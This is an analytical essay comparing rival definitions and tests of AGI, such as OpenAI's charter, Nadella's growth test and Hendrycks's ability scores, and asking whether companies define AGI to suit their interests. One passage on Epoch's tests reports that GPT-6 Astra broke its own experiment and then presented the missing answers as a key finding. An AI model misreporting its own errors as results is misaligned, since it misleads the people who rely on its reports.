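AI has added very little to GDP by the standard of Nadella's test. On 9 November 2026, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent. An economy growing at 10 percent a year adds more than that every month, about 0.8 percent.

AI's share of growth over a short period can look much larger. Furman also calculated that AI investment accounted for nearly 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025, according to Reportify's *Most US Growth Now Rides on AI*. Growth was slow in those months, so even a modest amount of investment could make up most of it. Imports also make a large difference. If an American company buys $1 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP, so the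 purchase itself adds nothing. Furman noted in his November article that most of the money spent on data centres goes on imports, so building them adds much less to GDP than it costs.

Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, says the boom also supports the economy because hopes of future profits push up share prices, and people who feel richer spend more. In the same November article, Furman put the combined gain from building and the stock market at about 0.6 percent of GDP.

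Neither effect requires AI to do any useful work. Even if every data centre stood empty, the builders would have earned their wages, and shareholders would feel rich until they learned that the centres were unused. Nadella is aware of this, and told Patel that growth "can't just be supply-side", meaning that it has to come from the industries that use AI. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a telltale sign of a bubble would be if only technology companies benefited, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026). Angelo (2026) reported from the same conversation that Nadella was worried about growth from investment alone.

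Productivity, the output from an hour of work, is better evidence that AI is useful. According to ITIF, American productivity grew by an average of 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6 percent a year since then. If hours worked stayed about the same, 10 percent economic growth would require productivity to grow more than four times as fast as it did from 1947 to 2007.

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 because businesses were starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI, as the J-curve predicts. But productivity growth varies a lot from year to year and can rise for other reasons, such as companies laying off their least productive workers. In his November article, Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Even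 if AI caused the whole increase, it would be a small part of the 10 percent growth that Nadella's test requires.

Investment gives a more optimistic picture, because companies are spending as if they expect much faster growth. Wachter and Wachter infer from this spending how large a productivity boom would justify it, since the companies risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow to match. This is a good way to measure what investors believe, but investors could be wrong. When Patel compared the AI boom with the building of the railways, Nadella reminded him that railway investors had lost a lot of money.

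### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

A system could do all the work people do and still fail the growth test if businesses adopted it slowly. Suppose it would eventually make the economy 61 percent larger. If businesses adopted it steadily over five years, it would add 10 percent a year and pass. If they took 20 years, it would add only 2.4 percent a year, which falls well short even with ordinary growth of 3 percent on top.

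This example also shows a problem with using a growth rate. After the five years, growth goes back to normal. By this test, AGI would have arrived in the first year and gone away in the sixth, even though people were using it more than ever. Nadella could avoid this by saying that AGI has arrived once growth reaches 10 percent, even if it slows down later. He would also have to say how long the fast growth must last, since a single good year might be an accident.

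Single countries have often reached 10 percent growth without AGI. American output grew by more than 15 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, as the country armed itself for war. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there on paper. These cases are a serious problem for a test of one country, but less so for Nadella's, which concerns the world or all developed countries together. Moving patents from one country to another doesn't raise world GDP. Ten years of 10 percent growth across the developed world, after inflation and in most industries, would be hard to explain without a very powerful new technology. Patel made a similar point in the February interview. Growth of that size would add tens of trillions of dollars to the economy, while total wages are around $60 trillion, so it would almost have to involve machines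 doing a large part of human work.

That technology might still not be AGI, because thousands of narrow systems, each running one kind of mine, farm or factory, could perhaps produce the same growth without a general system. Like the profit threshold in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, the growth test can show that a technology is valuable without showing that it is general. But the test is much more likely to miss a general system than to indicate one that doesn't exist.

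### Does only the benefit matter?

Nadella's best reply is that it hardly matters if his test misses such a system. A hospital wants its patients to wait less and recover sooner, and a brilliant model that stays in a laboratory doesn't help them, even if it meets the charter's definition. He applies this to the public as well. At Madrona he said that AI companies' "social permission" to invest so much would have to come from productivity gains that show up in economic growth. The public can reasonably expect this, since data centres use land, electricity and chips that other people want. Liberty Street Economics found that demand from AI had been pushing up prices for two years, and that buyers of consumer electronics were now paying part of the cost.

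The reply is weaker when the concern is danger. A model that could help someone design a biological weapon would be dangerous as soon as that person had access to it, regardless of economic growth. Governments and safety researchers therefore need to know what a system can do before it affects the economy.

Growth also doesn't measure who benefits. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, of which workers receive 60 percent. It grows at 10 percent a year for ten years and reaches $259 billion, but machines have replaced so many people that workers receive only 20 percent. The economy has passed Nadella's test every year, yet workers' total pay has fallen from $60 billion to $52 billion. Nadella told Patel that a stable democracy can't have a return on capital and none on labour, and in November 2026 he doubted that anyone could win an election in such an economy. By his own account,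 then, 10 percent growth isn't enough to make AI a success. He would also need a condition on wages or how widely the gains are shared, and he hasn't given a figure for one.

### Suleyman's earlier test

Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division under Nadella, proposed his test in 2023, before he joined the company. An AI would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform with very little human help. It would need to find a product people want, get a manufacturer to make it, arrange delivery and advertise it. Suleyman meant this to test for "artificial capable intelligence", his term for a stage before AGI. Although the test measures money, it is closer to a capability definition than Nadella's, because one system can pass it in a few months without changing the economy. It is also easier to pass by luck. If 100 systems each staked their $100,000 on a gamble with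 a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold return, about ten of them would succeed. A system might also make its $900,000 entirely by taking customers from other shops, which would add nothing to the economic growth that Nadella's test measures. Suleyman's division has since adopted a goal that neither test measures. In Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) he calls it "Humanist Superintelligence", meaning highly capable AI designed to serve people.

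## The definitions applied to the same cases

The five standards can be compared point by point:

| Standard | What it measures | Compared with whom | How broad | Must anyone use the system? | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter definition | Performance at work, with high autonomy | "Humans", not specified | Most economically valuable work | No | Nobody named, so OpenAI in practice |
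| Five-level scale | What kind of system it is | A person with a doctorate at level two, an organisation at level five | Not specified | No | OpenAI |
| Levels of AGI | Performance and generality | Adults who have the skill in question | Most non-physical tasks, plus metacognition | No | Nobody named |
| Hassabis's standard | Cognitive capabilities | Humans, possibly the best who ever lived | All of them | No | Nobody named, though he has suggested top experts |
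| Nadella's test | Economic growth | A fixed figure of 10 percent | The whole economy | Yes | National statistical offices |

Four cases, one real and three imaginary, show how much these differences matter.

### The strongest models of late 2026

By mid-November 2026, AI systems had proved several well-known conjectures. That month, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind the force that holds atomic nuclei together (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). The written version runs to 1,147 pages. A few days earlier, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing in less than three days (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*).

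AI does less well at ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored each result against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

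A month later, Hong (2026) published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 points, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Benchmark results alone would therefore not have predicted the 17-percentage-point gap in Hong's results.

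A report that meets 13 of 20 requirements scores 65 percent, but finding and fixing the seven failures might take longer than writing the report did. The score therefore doesn't measure how much of the work is finished. The failures can also be serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

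No model passed any task, but this slightly understates what the models can do, because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first attempt. The result also depends on the comparison group, since two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Other testers have been more impressed. Latent Space called GPT-6 Astra a fully capable AI engineer after using it for more than 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

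These models don't meet the charter's definition. Epoch's tasks are mostly computer work, which ought to suit the models, but the best agent fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The models fail Nadella's test even more clearly, because AI has added so little to economic growth.

These models do not meet Hassabis's standard for AGI because they are inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-open problems in mathematics and scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But it also mistook its own error for a discovery. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests weak metacognition.

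On OpenAI's five-level scale, the proofs are level-four work, but AI is much less inventive in some other fields. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's agents are also still unreliable at level three.

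Levels of AGI is the hardest standard to apply. Its "competent" grade requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most tasks, and Epoch's employees are probably better than the median researcher. A model could therefore fail Epoch's test and still be competent AGI. Mollick (2026) uses a similar standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that requires AI to match most human experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on computers. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI but acknowledges that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. The best models are at least emerging AGI and may be close to competent, but nobody has run the tests needed to determine their grade.

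### A system nobody may use

Suppose a company builds a system that does every desk job better than the professionals who do it now. The government fears mass unemployment and bans all use of the system except for testing.

Under Levels of AGI, the system is at least competent AGI, provided it also does well at cognitive tasks that nobody is paid for. The ban makes no difference, because Morris and colleagues rejected deployment as a requirement, partly because of cases like this. Under the charter, the system is AGI if desk work makes up most economically valuable work, which may depend on whether work is measured by wages or hours. The ban doesn't matter here either if "highly autonomous" describes what a system could do. On the five-level scale, the system reaches level five for an insurance broker or a design agency but not for a hospital.

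Hassabis's verdict would depend on how good the system is. Theoretical physics is desk work, so a system that outdid the greatest physicists could presumably pass his relativity test, but one that outdid only typical physicists might not. It could also lack abilities that few desk jobs require, such as noticing that a child is frightened.

The system hasn't affected growth, so it doesn't count as AGI under Nadella's test. The test therefore can't help the government decide whether to lift the ban.

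### Narrow tools and fast growth

One hypothetical case is a set of 5,000 programs, each of which runs one kind of mine, factory, farm or laboratory and can do nothing else. Together they make the world economy grow by 10 percent a year.

This passes Nadella's test. But *Levels of AGI* would not classify any of the programs as AGI, because each is narrow, even if all are superhuman at their own jobs. They also fail Hassabis's standard, since none has more than a few human capabilities.

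The tools could come to meet the charter's definition over time. Suppose that all the growth comes from tools taking over people's tasks, and that the people move to the tasks that remain. After one year the economy is 1.1 times as large, so the tools must have taken over 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9 percent, of the hours people originally worked. They take over half of those hours only when the economy has doubled, a little over seven years after the fast growth began. From then on, the tools together do most of the original work, so the charter's plural "systems" could cover them. But they would not meet the definition in the 2019 contract with Microsoft however long the growth lasted, because it required "a system".

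On the five-level scale, a program that only operates mining machinery has no level, because it can't hold a conversation. If it also handled the mine's orders, wages and safety inspections, it would do the work of an organisation and so reach level five, even though it still couldn't hold a conversation.

### The median adult at twice the price

The last system matches the median adult in every mental faculty. It costs $60 an hour to run, while a person doing the same work costs $30.

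This system would meet Hassabis's standard, whatever its price, if he required only ordinary human ability, but it would fail if AGI had to match Einstein. It would also fail the charter's test, which requires AGI to outperform people, because it only matches them and most professional work requires training that the median adult doesn't have. Because it lacks that training, Levels of AGI would rate it only "emerging", the grade ChatGPT received in 2023, although it learns from experience much better than ChatGPT did.

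On the five-level scale, this system might qualify for level three without qualifying for level two. The median adult can work for several days without supervision, but Bloomberg's description of level two requires the problem-solving ability of a person with a doctorate. (OpenAI's own document requires only "human-level problem-solving", which the system has.)

Price does matter under Nadella's test, because few employers would pay twice as much for the same work. The example is plausible. In June 2026 Fortune quoted an Nvidia executive as saying that computing cost far more than the employee. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, likewise think many tasks can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. They built their benchmark around 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and deliberately left out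 government and real estate.

If computing costs fell fourfold in a year, the imaginary system would cost $15 an hour, half as much as a person. Employers would then have a strong reason to buy it, and growth might rise, which could change Nadella's verdict even though the system's abilities had stayed the same.

### Which standards imply which

One standard implies another if every system that meets the first must also meet the second. The four cases rule out most such connections:

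| Standard | Best models of late 2026 | Banned desk worker | 5,000 narrow tools | Costly median adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter definition | No | Yes, if desk work is most work | Possibly, after about seven years | No |
| Five-level scale | Some level-four work, unreliable at level three | Level five for office-based organisations | None, or level five | Level three, arguably not two |
| Levels of AGI | Emerging, perhaps near competent | Competent or higher | Narrow only | Emerging |
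| Hassabis's standard | No | Only if it matches the best humans in everything | No | Only if ordinary ability is enough |
| Nadella's test | No | No | Yes | No |

Nadella's test is independent of the definitions in the charter and Levels of AGI. The banned system can meet both definitions without producing any economic growth. The narrow tools produce growth for years before they could meet the charter's definition, and they do so without ever being general.

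If ordinary human ability is enough for Hassabis, a system can also meet either his standard or the charter's without meeting the other. The median system meets his because it has every capability, but it fails the charter's because it can't outperform professionals. The banned system meets the charter's by outperforming professionals at desk work, but it may fail his because it may lack a capability their jobs don't use.

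A system that met the demanding version of Hassabis's standard would match the best humans at every cognitive task. It would therefore reach at least the 99th percentile on all of them, which would make it virtuoso AGI. It would also meet the charter's definition if most valuable work is desk work and the system can work alone. But it wouldn't necessarily produce growth, because a government could ban it or its owner could keep it secret.

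A system that meets Hassabis's definition of AGI would probably also count as virtuoso under *Levels of AGI*, but a virtuoso system may not meet his definition, because *Levels of AGI* lets it fail some tasks and he doesn't. Across companies, evidence that a system meets one standard is only weak evidence that it meets another.

### Ten abilities and a percentage

One of the most precise definitions comes from outside the three companies. *A Definition of AGI* requires AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote the paper with 32 coauthors, including Marcus and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

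Hendrycks and his coauthors base their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over decades by giving people many kinds of mental test and analysing which scores tend to rise and fall together. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. They left out six physical or sensory ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and defined ten abilities for machines from the rest. Each ability adds up to 10 percentage points to a system's score, and a system needs 100% to be AGI.

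| Ability | Examples | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of a changing list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story or a user's corrections | 0 | 0 |
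| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total was more than double GPT-4's, but its score for storing long-term memories was still zero. A system could score 90 percent without being able to store new memories, and the last 10 percent might be harder to achieve than the rest, so the total isn't a reliable measure of how close a system is to AGI. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

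Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100 percent, so their definition, like Hassabis's, demands every ability on its list, but the list is easier. It covers what well-educated people can commonly do, and explicitly not the combined abilities of all of them, so an AI would not have to rediscover relativity. Some questions are very simple, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow anyone to assess a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition less dependent on its authors than a company's private tests would be, though two assessors might choose different tests and get different totals.

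They don't seem to have published scores for newer models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still uses the old scores. Today's best models would surely score above 57 percent, but they probably wouldn't reach 100, since Google's Vinyals still described learning from experience as missing in the spring of 2026.

The banned desk worker would score close to 100 percent but might lose points on tasks such as keeping a beat. The narrow tools would fail. The median adult would also fail, by a small margin, because the questions are written for people with a good education. One is about Iran's Guardian Council and another is about a pose in classical sculpture. The median adult's high price would make no difference, since Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "human-level AI" from "economy-level AI" and don't try to predict automation.

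### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones, writing in June 2026, assesses definitions instead of AI systems. The purpose is to find out how well each type of definition could settle a public dispute about whether AGI has arrived. There are six criteria, and five of them receive a score of low, partial or high:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
- whether the definition requires breadth that nobody can adjust after seeing the results
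- whether it is explicit about autonomy
- whether the standard or comparison group is clear
- whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time.

The sixth, independence, is an unscored audit of who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones thinks a score for independence would be falsely precise, and does not add up the other five scores because a total would hide the differences between definitions.

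| Type of definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating humans at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing workers (the charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| A grid of abilities (Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching a human profile (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
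| Learning new skills efficiently (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Refusing to set a threshold | Low | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Aguilera Briones scores the charter "partial" for one criterion, on the grounds that it doesn't state a position on autonomy. That justification is weak, because the charter explicitly requires "highly autonomous systems". The score may still be right, since "highly" is vague.

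The last two measurable types have identical scores but could now classify the same model differently. When Aguilera Briones assessed them, neither type supported calling the systems of the time AGI. The best entry in a 2025 competition had solved only 24 percent of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test based on Chollet's definition. GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on the newer ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI quotes the test's organisers as saying that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. If Astra can't store long-term memories, it might meet Chollet's standard but fail Hendrycks's. A high score therefore shows that a definition is clear without establishing that it is the right one.

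Aguilera Briones doesn't score Nadella's test, but it would do well on testability, and independent statisticians would supply the result. It would do badly on breadth and autonomy because it sets no requirements for what any system can do. Hassabis's standard requires more breadth than any of the others, but it is harder to test because he hasn't made clear which humans a system has to match.

The scores would also depend on the definition's purpose. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition meant to trigger safety measures early should allow for false alarms, but one used to settle contracts shouldn't.

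### Should researchers drop the goal?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as their goal. Besides the illusion of consensus, they describe five problems that they think talk of AGI makes worse. Vague goals lead to experiments that can't fail. Researchers present choices about which abilities matter as purely technical, although these choices are partly moral and political. Money, fashion or luck can determine what a field pursues, and the paper cites the emphasis on economic value in OpenAI's charter as an example. Researchers also use "generality" as a reason to postpone deciding what a system is for, and people outside the field have too little say.

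Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people, with more than one approach to each. A hospital might ask for software that finds tuberculosis on chest X-rays where there is no radiologist. Doctors could say whom it should help, how accurate it must be and when it has failed, and nobody can yet do all of that for AGI. If researchers need one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This suggestion is much less persuasive, because people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about AGI.

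One argument for defining AGI is that regulation and contracts already depend on the term. OpenAI and Microsoft instead solved their problem by replacing the term with fixed dates and a cap on payments, which is the sort of specificity that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend.

The strongest reply is that generality matters in itself, and a list of specific goals leaves it out. Translators replaced by software that can only translate can retrain as bookkeepers, but retraining won't help for long if the same system can also learn bookkeeping and whatever they try next. A government that tracked progress on translation and bookkeeping separately could miss this danger, because it comes from one system being able to learn both.

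The pursuit of general systems has also served specific goals. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, helped solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. Probably no single use would have justified the cost of developing it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that this success partly reflects how much money went into general models, and that nobody knows what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. They could also accept that generality is worth measuring without accepting AGI as a goal. The reply is therefore a stronger defence of keeping the concept of AGI than of trying to build it. Governments need to know how many kinds of work one system can learn, even if they would prefer that nobody built one that could learn them all.

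## Whether each definition serves its company's interests

The best-known definitions of AGI come from companies that stand to gain or lose money by the answer. A cynic would say that each company picked the definition that pays: OpenAI wants AGI to arrive early, Microsoft wants it to arrive late, and Google wants to deny that a rival has built it. To make this charge stick, the cynic has to establish three premises:

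1. The company gains if the threshold for AGI is in a certain place.
2. The company's definition puts the threshold there.
3. Without that interest, the company would have chosen a different definition.

A definition that suits a company's interests is only weak evidence that the company chose it out of self-interest, because almost any definition suits somebody's business. Suppose self-interested companies choose a convenient definition 90 percent of the time, while companies that care only about accuracy end up with one 60 percent of the time by chance. Someone who thought a company equally likely to be either kind, and then learned that its definition was convenient, should raise the probability of self-interest only from 50 to 60 percent.

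Contracts and accounts show what a company gains, and applying a definition to real systems shows roughly where its threshold is. It is much harder to establish what the company would have chosen if it had nothing to gain, since nobody can find out what Nadella would have said if Microsoft had never invested in OpenAI. An interest can't explain a definition the company adopted before it had that interest. If the company changed its definition when its interest changed, that is evidence that the interest influenced the definition. It also helps to know whether people with nothing to gain define AGI in much the same way, and whether anyone inside the company discussed the definition in terms of money.

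### What OpenAI stood to gain

Until 27 April 2026, OpenAI had an obvious interest in AGI arriving early, because AGI would have reduced Microsoft's rights and, under the October 2025 terms, ended OpenAI's payments.

OpenAI still has an interest in impressing investors. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that talk of AGI helped OpenAI raise billions of dollars, and that its head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas". OpenAI also plans to list its shares. Its finance chief told staff in August 2026 that this would happen in 2027 or sooner, according to the Chinese news report *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (新智元, 2026). The report argues that Altman needs to deliver AGI before the listing, so that investors see a company that has reached its goal and not one that burns money on models. It cites an estimate that OpenAI would be worth $1.06 trillion on its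 first day of trading, against $1.82 trillion for Anthropic.

This is speculation about Altman's motives, but the incentive is real. If a declaration of AGI raised a value of $1.06 trillion by 5 percent, OpenAI's shareholders would gain $53 billion. That is more than the $30 billion OpenAI would have saved under the October 2025 terms in the earlier example of a declaration in 2028. (Companies that supply the laboratories also profit from optimism: 新智元 reports that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in August 2026 that for many tasks AGI was already here.)

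But OpenAI benefits from reaching AGI early only up to a point. A company that has already built what it raised money for will find it harder to raise more, so OpenAI is best served if investors think that AGI is close, or that something bigger will follow it.

### What OpenAI's leaders said, and when

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning towards superintelligence (Slashdot, *OpenAI Now Knows How To Build AGI, Says Altman*). Rumours then spread that the company had already built AGI in secret. Altman denied them on X on 20 January: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025).

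By that summer he seemed tired of the word. The Enlightened Spectator, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how he went from calling AGI "a very sloppy term" to "not a super-useful term". He made the later remark on CNBC. Goldman, writing in late August, connects the change of tone partly with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that month to disappointment.

In December, Sam Altman suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much, and move on to superintelligence, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He suggested defining superintelligence as a system that does a better job as president of the United States, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person could, even with AI's help. He also said of AGI that "we never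 defined that", although OpenAI's charter has contained a definition since 2018.

Altman made his boldest claim in a Forbes profile by Richard Nieva in February 2026. "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it," he said, according to Techmeme's *A profile of Sam Altman*. Nadella disagreed. *Latest Analysis*, a short summary of the exchange, quotes him as saying "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI" and calling the two companies "frenemies". A few days later, Altman said he had meant "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

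Brockman reportedly said that spring that OpenAI was about 80 percent of the way there. 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* attributes the same figure to the company's executives, and 新智元 reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought in August that 20 percent remained. These figures are less exact than they sound, because OpenAI's executives were not using a published list of abilities like the ten that Hendrycks and colleagues use. The remaining 20 percent could also take longer than the first 80.

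In *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, Heath (26 August 2026) reported that Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. According to 新智元, Altman also expected Astra to be the first model to invent something important, which he considered very characteristic of AGI.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, Brockman said of AGI, "I think we're there", although he left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He told reporters that he had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026).

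In November an interviewer at a Semafor conference asked Altman whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement. He answered that, as with AGI, it was hard to draw a clear line between having it and not having it. People shared a clip of this as an announcement that OpenAI had built AGI, but 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现* (2026) explains that it wasn't. When asked whether AI was designing OpenAI's next models without human supervision, Altman said "absolutely not".

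The table sets these claims against the contract with Microsoft.

| Date | Claim | Standard the speaker used | Could AGI have reduced Microsoft's rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | The "traditional" one, presumably the charter's | Yes |
| January 2025 | OpenAI hasn't built it | None given | Yes |
| August 2025 | The term isn't very useful | None | Yes |
| December 2025 | AGI "went whooshing by" | None, since Altman said nobody had defined it | Yes, if the expert panel agreed |
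| February 2026 | "Basically" built, then only in a spiritual sense | None given | Yes, if the expert panel agreed |
| August 2026 | An internal system by the end of the year | Altman's own judgment, with weight on invention | No |
| September 2026 | "I think we're there" | The reader's own | No |
| November 2026 | There is no clear line | None | No |

### Did the contract drive the claims?

OpenAI's leaders were broadly more cautious about claiming AGI before April 2026, when AGI could have cost Microsoft its rights, than they were afterwards. During the earlier period, Altman denied having built it, dismissed the term and took back his one near-declaration. Brockman made his claim, which he didn't take back, more than four months after the clause had ended. If they had been talking up AGI to escape from the contract, they should have made their boldest claims while the clause was still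 in force.

The remark about the term's usefulness is especially hard to attribute to the contract. OpenAI was renegotiating the agreement with Microsoft at the time and wanted to keep AGI in it. Its chief executive's televised remark that the term wasn't much use can't have helped its negotiators.

But a cynic could reply that nothing Altman said in an interview could have triggered the clause, which required a formal decision by the board and later a verdict from the expert panel as well. OpenAI could have played AGI down in public while privately preparing a declaration. Altman also had reasons other than honesty to be cautious. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power, and it announced new investors at the end of February 2026, so a public quarrel that month about whether Microsoft's rights were ending would have been badly timed.

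People inside OpenAI also seem to have thought about AGI in contractual terms. In 2025 executives discussed declaring AGI because of a coding agent, which would have been a very lenient use of the charter's definition. Goldman cites a *Wired* report of an internal debate over a paper on measuring AI progress. Some people at OpenAI worried that publishing it could complicate declaring later that the company had achieved AGI.

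The debate about the paper suggests that a vague threshold served OpenAI's interests at least as much as a low one. Suppose the paper had set out 50 tests, and the company's best model passed 30. If the board had then declared the model to be AGI, Microsoft's lawyers could have cited the 20 failed tests to challenge the decision. Without published tests, the board would have had much more freedom to make that declaration.

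So the contract probably affected how some people at OpenAI thought about declaring AGI and what they were willing to write down. It doesn't explain what Altman and Brockman said in public.

### Did the need for money?

Fundraising explains the public claims better. OpenAI needed capital both before and after April 2026, and investors would want AGI to be close or only just reached, with superintelligence still to come. OpenAI's leaders mostly described it that way throughout that period.

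The lack of a standard for AGI would also suit a company preparing to sell shares. Shareholders can sue a listed company over a false statement of fact, such as a claim that its model does 60 percent of paid work better than professionals. It is much harder to sue over a remark that the AGI era has begun. Siegler quotes Brockman telling reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", and in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* Brockman called it "this blurry thing" that people define for themselves.

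Brockman's view might also be true. Models improved between January 2025 and September 2026, so even an honest observer would have made bolder claims by the end of that period. Anyone who has watched models succeed at mathematics and fail at office work has good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive on a particular day. The timing of his claims therefore doesn't show whether he is sincere, promoting his company, or both.

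Another reason for care is that critics have accused Altman of self-interest whichever position he took. When he talks up AGI, they say he is making a sales pitch. When he called the term not very useful, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that this was a way to avoid regulation. Tegmark thought it was smarter for the companies to discuss AGI privately with investors, and compared them to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Both accusations could be right on different occasions, but if anything Altman says about AGI counts as evidence of self-interest, no single statement is much evidence of it.

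The most recent statements illustrate the difficulty. On 30 November, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman and Brockman wanted the laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. Two days later, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported Altman's prediction that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. On 7 December, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he thinks the world is on the eve of the singularity, which usually means the point where AI improves itself too fast for people to foresee the results. He wants the laboratories to agree on how fast they let that happen.

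It isn't obvious whose interests this serves. Shared limits would slow OpenAI as well as its competitors, and a company that only wanted to sell shares would be unlikely to campaign for them. But warning that its next product may be too intelligent is also effective advertising. 金融界 reports that Altman said in November that OpenAI could have gone further with self-improvement but slowed down because it couldn't guarantee safety. If that is accurate, the company has already given up some progress, which is better evidence of sincerity than a warning alone.

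### The charter's definition is a poor fit for the charge

The charge of self-interest is weaker against OpenAI's written definition than against its leaders' remarks. OpenAI published that definition in its 2018 charter, a year before Microsoft invested and before OpenAI had a for-profit arm. The contract with Microsoft didn't exist yet, so OpenAI can't have chosen the wording to escape it. The 2019 contract took its definition from the charter.

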